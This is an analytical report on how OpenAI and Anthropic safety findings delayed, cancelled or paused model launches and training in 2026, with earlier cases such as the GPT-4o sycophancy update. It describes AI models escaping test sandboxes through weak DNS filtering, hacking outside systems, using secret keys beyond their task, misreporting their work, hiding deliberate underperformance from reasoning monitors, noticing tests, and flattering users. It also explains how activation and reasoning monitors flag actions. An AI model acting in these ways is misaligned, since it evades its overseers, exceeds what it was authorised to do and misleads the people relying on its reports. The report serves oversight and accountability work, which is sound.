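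The incident therefore best explains the two-week halt, while the framework best explains Astra's extra restrictions and Critical rating. Their effects on the release are harder to separate. OpenAI might have met the framework's requirements with much weaker controls on its research systems if the incident hadn't happened, but only the framework set a published threshold that obliged it to treat Astra differently from Sol. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

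### How long was the delay?

OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after announcing the finding. The finding could therefore have delayed the launch by at most 27 days, and the actual delay may have been much shorter. For example, the delay was 14 days if OpenAI had planned to launch on 20 August, and there was none if it had always planned to launch in early September.

OpenAI has not published the planned release date for Astra, but there is good evidence that it changed its plan. A White House official said in August that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its "plans to delay the release", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks.

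The July incident may have caused an additional delay. The 27 days do not include any time lost before 7 August because of the two-week halt in training. But some of OpenAI's work in August, such as finishing the system card and preparing the product, would have been necessary for any launch.

The delay was costly even if it was short. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue without slowing down. If OpenAI had wanted only to look careful, it could have announced new rules without stopping its largest training run.

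### The safeguards that OpenAI added

The largest practical change is that OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, including in training and testing. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

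The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This gives safety staff a standing instruction to interrupt a training run without first having to persuade an executive, although the rule covers research emergencies, not launch decisions.

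OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. The change affected the product as well as the research, because OpenAI extended a similar system to customers when it launched Astra.

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of the models without their outer safeguards:

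| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests that use jailbreaks to get forbidden hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks an off-limits system when its assigned hacking task is extremely hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around warnings or access restrictions at work | 64% | 19% |
| Tries to get around a safety monitor that has blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |

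OpenAI built the test with the off-limits system after the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems when it could not solve its assigned problem. OpenAI's figure for Sol is 56% in the post of 1 September and 48% in the launch announcement, both well above Astra's zero.

The improvement in refusals is probably real but hard to measure precisely. OpenAI warns in its system card that it designed the attacks in its fixed set of jailbreak tests to beat earlier models, so those models should be expected to do badly. OpenAI took half of the attacks from a system it had not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar tricks. About one in twelve of the cybersecurity attempts behind the 91.5% figure still got past the model's own refusals, which is why OpenAI also relies on separate filters.

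These figures compare two models, not Astra before and after the delay, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks. Some of it must have come earlier, because OpenAI partly credited changes to Astra's pre-training. The monitoring is better evidence of what the delay achieved, because OpenAI introduced it for all of Astra's tool use after the August finding, then built the customers' version from it.

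### Who could use Astra, and for what

OpenAI released Astra in stages. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave only businesses access so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users were due to get the model within days. A wait that short could easily have been part of an ordinary product rollout.

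The limits on hacking were more substantial. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted security professionals. In tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code showing that a flaw could be exploited, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

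OpenAI restricted Astra's release through a familiar arrangement, which it applied more cautiously than before. The same programme raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that test from 5% to 90%, so OpenAI already kept most of this ability from ordinary users. For Astra, it also accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

### The problem that did not stop the launch

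OpenAI launched Astra even though it had become harder to monitor in one important way. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering, and OpenAI's monitors check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Astra was much better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When OpenAI told the models to follow an arbitrary rule there, such as avoiding certain words, Astra did so 60.9% of the time in passages of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

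In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so deliberately. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. This weakens any test of dangerous abilities, because reviewers need to know that the model is trying.

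Outside testers had further doubts. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the task and took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it is unclear whether it would act the same way in a real setting.

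Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had only three days to test Astra. It found little misbehaviour, but Astra's reasoning often referred to the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo therefore judged that its results were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends).

OpenAI disclosed these problems. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, listed the loss of monitorability among the most important things to know about the model. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it did not specify the limit. It argued that it could still launch Astra because the model respected safety restrictions better than Sol did, and because most of the worrying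 results came from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade its monitors.

That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the launch depend heavily on the model's good behaviour. If staff cannot always see what a model is doing, they need to be more confident that it will stay within its instructions and that its reports will be truthful. GPT-6.1 reportedly failed on both points.

### Who approved Astra's launch

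OpenAI's system card describes the same division of roles as the Preparedness Framework. Staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group drew on it to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card's wording suggests that the group supported the launch, but OpenAI published only a summary of the report, not the recommendation.

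None of OpenAI's posts identifies who ordered the pauses or describes anyone resisting them. The safety findings clearly affected the company's plans, but safety staff may not have needed to do much to persuade executives, who had just learned that OpenAI's models had hacked another company.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October launch. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

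Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to reporters. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and GPT-6.1 was more willing to go beyond its task without checking back. The other tested whether the model accurately reported what it had done.

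The system card for the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, gives examples of such failures. In one simulated task, a user asked the model to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. The model found the service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without the user's permission. In OpenAI's honesty tests, typical failures include claiming to have completed or checked work when the model has not.

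The two faults are worse together. A person can often undo an unauthorised action after reading an honest report of it. If the model also misreports what it did, the person may not know there is anything to undo.

OpenAI published no test figures for GPT-6.1. Ray reports that OpenAI saw "high levels of deception", which suggests a serious failure, but the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow one. Without the scores or the pass mark, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to release.

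### Who made the decision, and did a rule require it?

No public account identifies who cancelled GPT-6.1. Jain, the head of safety, explained the cancellation, so the safety team's findings were probably central to it. But under OpenAI's rules the chief executive makes the final decision on a launch, and Jain may have announced a decision that someone else made.

The written rules did not clearly require the cancellation. The Preparedness Framework covers dangerous abilities and the safeguards they need, and it does not bar a model merely for being less honest than its predecessor. It still gave reviewers a strong argument for cancelling. OpenAI had treated unauthorised actions by the model itself as one of the two main ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm, and had defended GPT-6 Astra's launch by pointing to its better behaviour. Reviewers could not easily make the same case for a successor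 that behaved worse.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also begun requiring new Astra models to pass "blocking" alignment tests before staff could use them widely as internal coding agents. GPT-6.1 may have failed one of these tests or a separate standard for public launches. OpenAI has not published the pass marks for either, so it is unclear whether the rules left executives any choice.

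This is still one of the strongest cases so far of a safety review changing a launch. OpenAI had planned a launch month, the finding came before the decision, and a named safety official explained how the two were connected. The evidence doesn't show whether anyone senior still wanted to launch after seeing the results, so it is unclear how much authority the safety team actually had.

### Other reasons to drop the model

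A model that lies about its work is also a bad product, because customers can't hand it long tasks if they have to check its reports. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI was also about to depend more on customers trusting its models to work unsupervised. On 29 September, the day after it confirmed the cancellation, it added information about dots, its always-on agents, to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model they run on.

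Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have, because the company already had other new products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before.

These considerations help explain the decision, but the safety explanation still holds. A company that cared only about sales could have launched the model with a warning and fixed it later. OpenAI had done something similar earlier in the year, when it released GPT-5.6 and disclosed in the system card that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

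OpenAI disclosed a decline in behaviour in one model but cancelled the next over a similar decline. GPT-6.1's decline may have been larger. The Hugging Face incident probably also made OpenAI less tolerant, because it had shown what a model that ignores the limits of its task could do. Astra's greater hacking ability made another such failure more dangerous.

The publicity does not look carefully planned, since a newspaper reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, gives a similar account based on The New York Times. OpenAI may have benefited from looking cautious, but customers also learned that its latest training had produced a more deceptive model.

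### Was cancelling the launch enough?

The cancellation can be criticised as too small a step, because a model can do harm without being released. An unreleased model had already helped to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI deactivated that model, but it has not given a comparable account of what happened to GPT-6.1. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". Judging the cancellation by that standard requires knowing whether staff and automated systems continued to use GPT-6.1, and with what access.

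The secrecy about the tests is another weakness. Outsiders cannot check the decision or later cite it as a precedent by showing that a new model scored worse than one the company had rejected. Even inside OpenAI, a standard that executives can reinterpret for each launch protects reviewers less than a fixed one.

There is also a good case for treating the cancellation as an example for other companies. OpenAI stopped the launch because of how the model behaved, without waiting for proof that it could cause a catastrophe. It acted before customers discovered the faults, and it named them publicly. Other developers could adopt a simple version of this standard by not releasing a new model if it is less honest or less obedient to limits than the one it replaces. This rule would be easier to apply than one that requires estimating the probability of disaster.

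It would also be strict. Models usually improve on some tests and get slightly worse on others, sometimes by chance, so a company that rejected every model with a decline might never launch anything. The company would need to decide in advance which declines matter and how large they have to be. OpenAI has not published such a rule.

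## Pausing training and keeping models inside the company

Cancelling a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not prevent harm during training or testing. In autumn 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, and Anthropic postponed training its next one. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models and briefly limited its use of them for its own research.

### Risks that begin before a release

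Anthropic's models also escaped from test environments in 2026. That summer, the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Faulty network isolation in an outside partner's tests let Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 reach real servers and upload malicious code to a public software library. The two companies affected did not notice until Anthropic told them.

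Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pause on 2 September, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

Keeping a model private also leaves its weights on the company's computers, where someone could steal them. The company can still use the model to build a more capable successor, a process AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. This ranges from routine help with code to a model designing its replacement without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the latter may soon be possible.

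Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered an unreleased model, called Model 2, that scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic might not have released Model 2 because it was specialised for internal work, too dangerous, or likely to speed up competitors. If danger was the reason, withholding the model from customers dealt with only part of the problem, because Anthropic's staff could still use it to advance AI research.

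### OpenAI's pause in September

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its latest models, testing them and letting them use tools. Four weeks earlier, it had restarted the large training run it had held back in August. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers continued as normal.

News reports suggest two different causes. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer. Its agents had exceeded their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. In one case, they found keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, which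 evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

OpenAI's own notice, as summarised by 北京商报, instead described an escape on 20 September. An agent in a closed test environment was looking for information but could not reach a search engine directly. It exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later and intervened. OpenAI's monitoring had improved a great deal since the Hugging Face hack, which the company took a week to notice.

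The September escape better explains the pause, because it exposed a fault in OpenAI's training systems that engineers could fix while training was stopped. But OpenAI considered this escape less serious than earlier ones, so embarrassment over the government websites may have made the company more willing to stop so much work.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did not announce a test for the safeguards or identify who would judge them, so it could end the pause whenever its own decision-makers were satisfied. It added blocks at two layers of its defences and warned that it would probably need to pause again.

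OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected training run. The model had escaped even though its training already penalised such behaviour, so OpenAI planned a new run with more measures to keep the model within its task. Abandoning the run is stronger evidence of a change than the pause, which has no publicly known end date. OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 three days after announcing the pause, but no public account connects that model to the abandoned run.

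Nobody has reported who ordered the wider pause. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an emergency procedure for pausing suspicious work, and the reviewers who responded to the alert may have used it. If they did, they had the authority to pause one run, but that would not show they could halt training across the company.

### What Anthropic postponed in November

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

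| Anthropic's measure | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model from November to January, by at least six weeks | Current products and other research | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Current products, and some internal use of new models | Anthropic judges its misuse classifiers good enough |
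| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Other uses of the new model, and research with older ones | The 14 days pass |

Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The reassignment is a more convincing sign of commitment than the delay alone, because those employees would otherwise have been making Anthropic's models more competitive.

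The six-week delay applies to the start of pretraining, months before any release. Amodei gave no length for the pause in releases. Some news reports confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company had put off a model's public release by six weeks.

That pause is the clearest case here of a safety finding changing a launch. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company had pushed back some launches because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He did not name the models, give their planned dates or say how far the classifiers fell short.

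In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with imprecise classifiers and accepted many false alarms. By November, it was holding new models back instead. Those models may have needed classifiers that missed fewer dangerous requests, or more false alarms could have made them too frustrating to use. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to tell whether either was the reason.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring. He did not say how long the delay lasted, but it went further than the 24-hour review Anthropic held before staff could widely use Mythos Preview.

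The 14-day wait is an experiment, and it applies only to models that advance the frontier of capabilities. The wait is automatic, so Anthropic holds a model back from capabilities research even if a safety team has not found a problem. But the commitment gives the team no way to extend the wait if two weeks of testing are not enough. Amodei suggested that legislation should start with 60 to 90 days and let a qualified government agency extend it.

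Amodei attributed all three decisions to "we", and nothing he described requires the company to get a safety team's consent before ending them. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's. They may notice if the company breaks its commitments, but they are not known to have the power to block training or a release.

### How much time the training delay gains

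The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explained that the estimate assumes other research and development continues. This is plausible if researchers can use the time to improve training methods and refine existing models, since the next model would start late but benefit from what they had learned.

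The group's forecasts come from a model of how AI could automate AI research. One step is to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) it would take to produce an AI that can replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to base this estimate on how much AI already speeds up programming. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how often the remainder doubles, and project that trend forward. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. After two doublings the remainder is 2, so they work three times as fast.

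Such projections are sensitive to their starting figures. In November, the group moved its forecasts forward after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then expected AI to surpass the best human teams at AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, but warned that their modelling might contain errors. Lifland also thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. It is best read as a rough sign that the delay is short.

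The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI increasingly automated research, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. That estimate uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation.

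The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that Anthropic could not stop, so six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally if it believes it might destroy the world. Amodei's reply to that position is that the danger depends on how companies build AI, and that a company near the front can persuade others to build it more carefully.

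Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the launch date, but if Anthropic's research loses only a few days, the delay sets the company back by less than six weeks. But slowing AI progress was not the main reason Amodei gave for the delay. Six weeks of security work could be well worth doing if it prevents the theft of the next model's weights, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

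Less flattering explanations are also possible. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. Anthropic has not published a training schedule that would answer this. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Investors did not seem alarmed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier in an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

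### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

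Axios relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, a large number for a story of this kind, so the article is unlikely to reflect one person's grievance. But the number of sources does not show how common the view is among the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and readers cannot check which models the sources had seen.

Neither company's reply contradicted the main claim. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This last point is a good objection to the internal-only policy that staff were debating, which would still allow the model to escape, be stolen or be used to build its successor.

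### Did employees' concerns change the decisions?

Staff raised concerns before the decisions at both companies, but there is little evidence that those concerns caused them. At OpenAI, Altman told a staff meeting in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. This followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI paused training about two weeks later. However, the escape on 20 September explains the timing even without staff pressure, and OpenAI did not make its pause conditional on its rivals' actions.

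Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training could have freed some chips for customers, but nobody has reported that as a motive, and it would not explain why OpenAI abandoned the affected run.

The Axios article is unlikely to have caused Anthropic's training delay. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so the company had probably decided to postpone it before the article appeared on 24 November. The worries behind the article were older and could have contributed. Amodei has a practical reason to take them seriously. He wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and those employees might leave if they lost confidence in the company. Replacing them would be expensive.

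That gives staff influence, but it does not give a safety team the authority to stop a launch. The pause in releases would be the best evidence of such authority, because somebody at Anthropic must have tested the misuse classifiers and reported that they fell short. But Amodei did not identify those people or say whether any manager had wanted to launch anyway.

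## Reviews that were overruled or had too little time

Google launched Bard in March 2023 although two of its reviewers had reportedly advised against it. Critics have since accused OpenAI, Google and Meta of putting other launches ahead of safety work. Most of these accusations have some basis, but the evidence that managers overruled a safety team is usually weaker than for Bard. In the best-documented case, a 2025 update to ChatGPT, the doubts OpenAI set aside came from model designers.

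### Did Altman try to skip the review of GPT-4 Turbo?

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, says Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, the joint review body with Microsoft. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's.

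Murati gave this account under oath, in a video deposition shown in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal had published a matching account more than a year earlier.

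Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had put screenshots in the memo (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Much of this material came from Murati's Slack messages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting (*OpenAI #12*). The memo therefore shows that Murati did not invent the story years later, but it does not add a second witness.

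Kwon is the closest to a second witness. He wrote to Murati at the time that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. His message is good evidence that the legal department had not given the advice, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, because a busy chief executive could also have misremembered a conversation in a way that suited him. OpenAI has dismissed the matter as unimportant. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that Musk lost the lawsuit, but his case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, so the result does not settle what Altman told Murati.

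Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 as if GPT-4 Turbo had skipped the board. Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through it. Her account is stronger evidence because she was under oath and describing her own actions. If she is right, the review took place and nobody overruled it. No public account describes what the board concluded or whether it asked for changes.

Mowshowitz thought that skipping the review would have been "not crazy" and that the real offence was misreporting the lawyer's opinion. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, argued for stricter habits at the same trial. She did not think Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India was very dangerous, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.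 Her argument applies at least as well to GPT-4 Turbo, because if a chief executive can exempt a model that seems harmless, reviewers can't check whether it is.

The episode is weak evidence that the board had power of its own. Murati, a senior executive, secured the review because she doubted what Altman had told her and could ask the top lawyer directly. Nothing suggests that the board knew its role was in question or could have insisted on seeing the model.

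### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a date its leaders had chosen. The model was the first big test of the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published five months earlier. That summer, The Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the date. The report relied on three unnamed people, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." They also said that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

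A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed to the Post that the team had run the evaluations in a single week. He said this was long enough to complete them, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that it was "just not the best way to do it". Afterwards, he said, the team's view was "Let's not do it again." The two sides still disagree about whether a week was enough.

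The team had prepared for the rush. It held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. In April, the team member had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

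The plan was clever because it gave the safety team a way to change which model the public got, and it made a bad result easier for executives to accept, since they would still have had something to launch. But it also kept the launch date fixed whatever the team found, and it could only work if a problem showed up clearly within the week. A worrying result that needed another two weeks of testing to confirm would have put the team in a difficult position, and the advisory group was short of time too.

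OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. Held said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. GPT-4o's new voice mode did reach users later than the text features, but this only partly answers the complaint, which concerned the tests for catastrophic risk on the model released in May.

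Two former employees supported the general criticism. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders left in February, so he can't have been describing the week in question, but his remark suggests that GPT-4o was not an isolated case.

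None of these people described a dangerous result that OpenAI ignored or a recommendation to postpone the launch. The employees who complained about the schedule had expected GPT-4o to pass. The case shows a safety team with too little time, not one that managers overruled. This may be the more common problem, since a team with a week to finish its work may never get far enough to object. Outsiders could not judge the tests until OpenAI published the system card in August.

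### The update that flattered its users

A sycophantic model flatters its users or agrees with them even when this is bad for them. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published eight days later, gives the fullest account. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In a Bloomberg example repeated in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

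The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer the model gives on several signals, including whether it is correct and safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

For this update, OpenAI added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to agree with users. OpenAI also made changes meant to improve how the model used fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on information it has about a user. Each change looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

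### Why the checks did not stop it

The update went through four kinds of check before the launch:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure disclosed |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new model |
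| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

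The user trial had a subtler weakness. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, and then used those ratings, among other measures, to decide whether the model was better. A model that had learned to please people could be expected to do well in such a trial, so this fault may have produced the good result.

Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong. They were experienced model designers who spent time talking to each new version, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". None explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour felt a little off but didn't identify why.

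OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. A week later, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measures.

OpenAI could probably have spent another week finding out what was bothering the testers without much harm. It has not mentioned any deadline, and it expected the update to be fairly subtle. Still, the decision to release was easier to defend at the time than it looks now, because a company that held back every update when a few colleagues felt uneasy would not release many.

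OpenAI's account is unusually good evidence that a company heard a warning before a launch and went ahead. OpenAI published it within days, and could have blamed the tests without disclosing that anyone had been uneasy. But it would be an exaggeration to call this an override, because OpenAI did not describe any tester recommending against the launch or identify who made the decision.

### How OpenAI withdrew the update and changed its rules

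OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored use of the new model over the weekend. By Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly a problem, and late that night staff changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the worst of it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The changes to the review process may matter more than the withdrawal. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (inventing facts), but had used those results more to track its overall progress than to stop a release. After the withdrawal, it promised to block launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good.

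OpenAI also said it would:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch;
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
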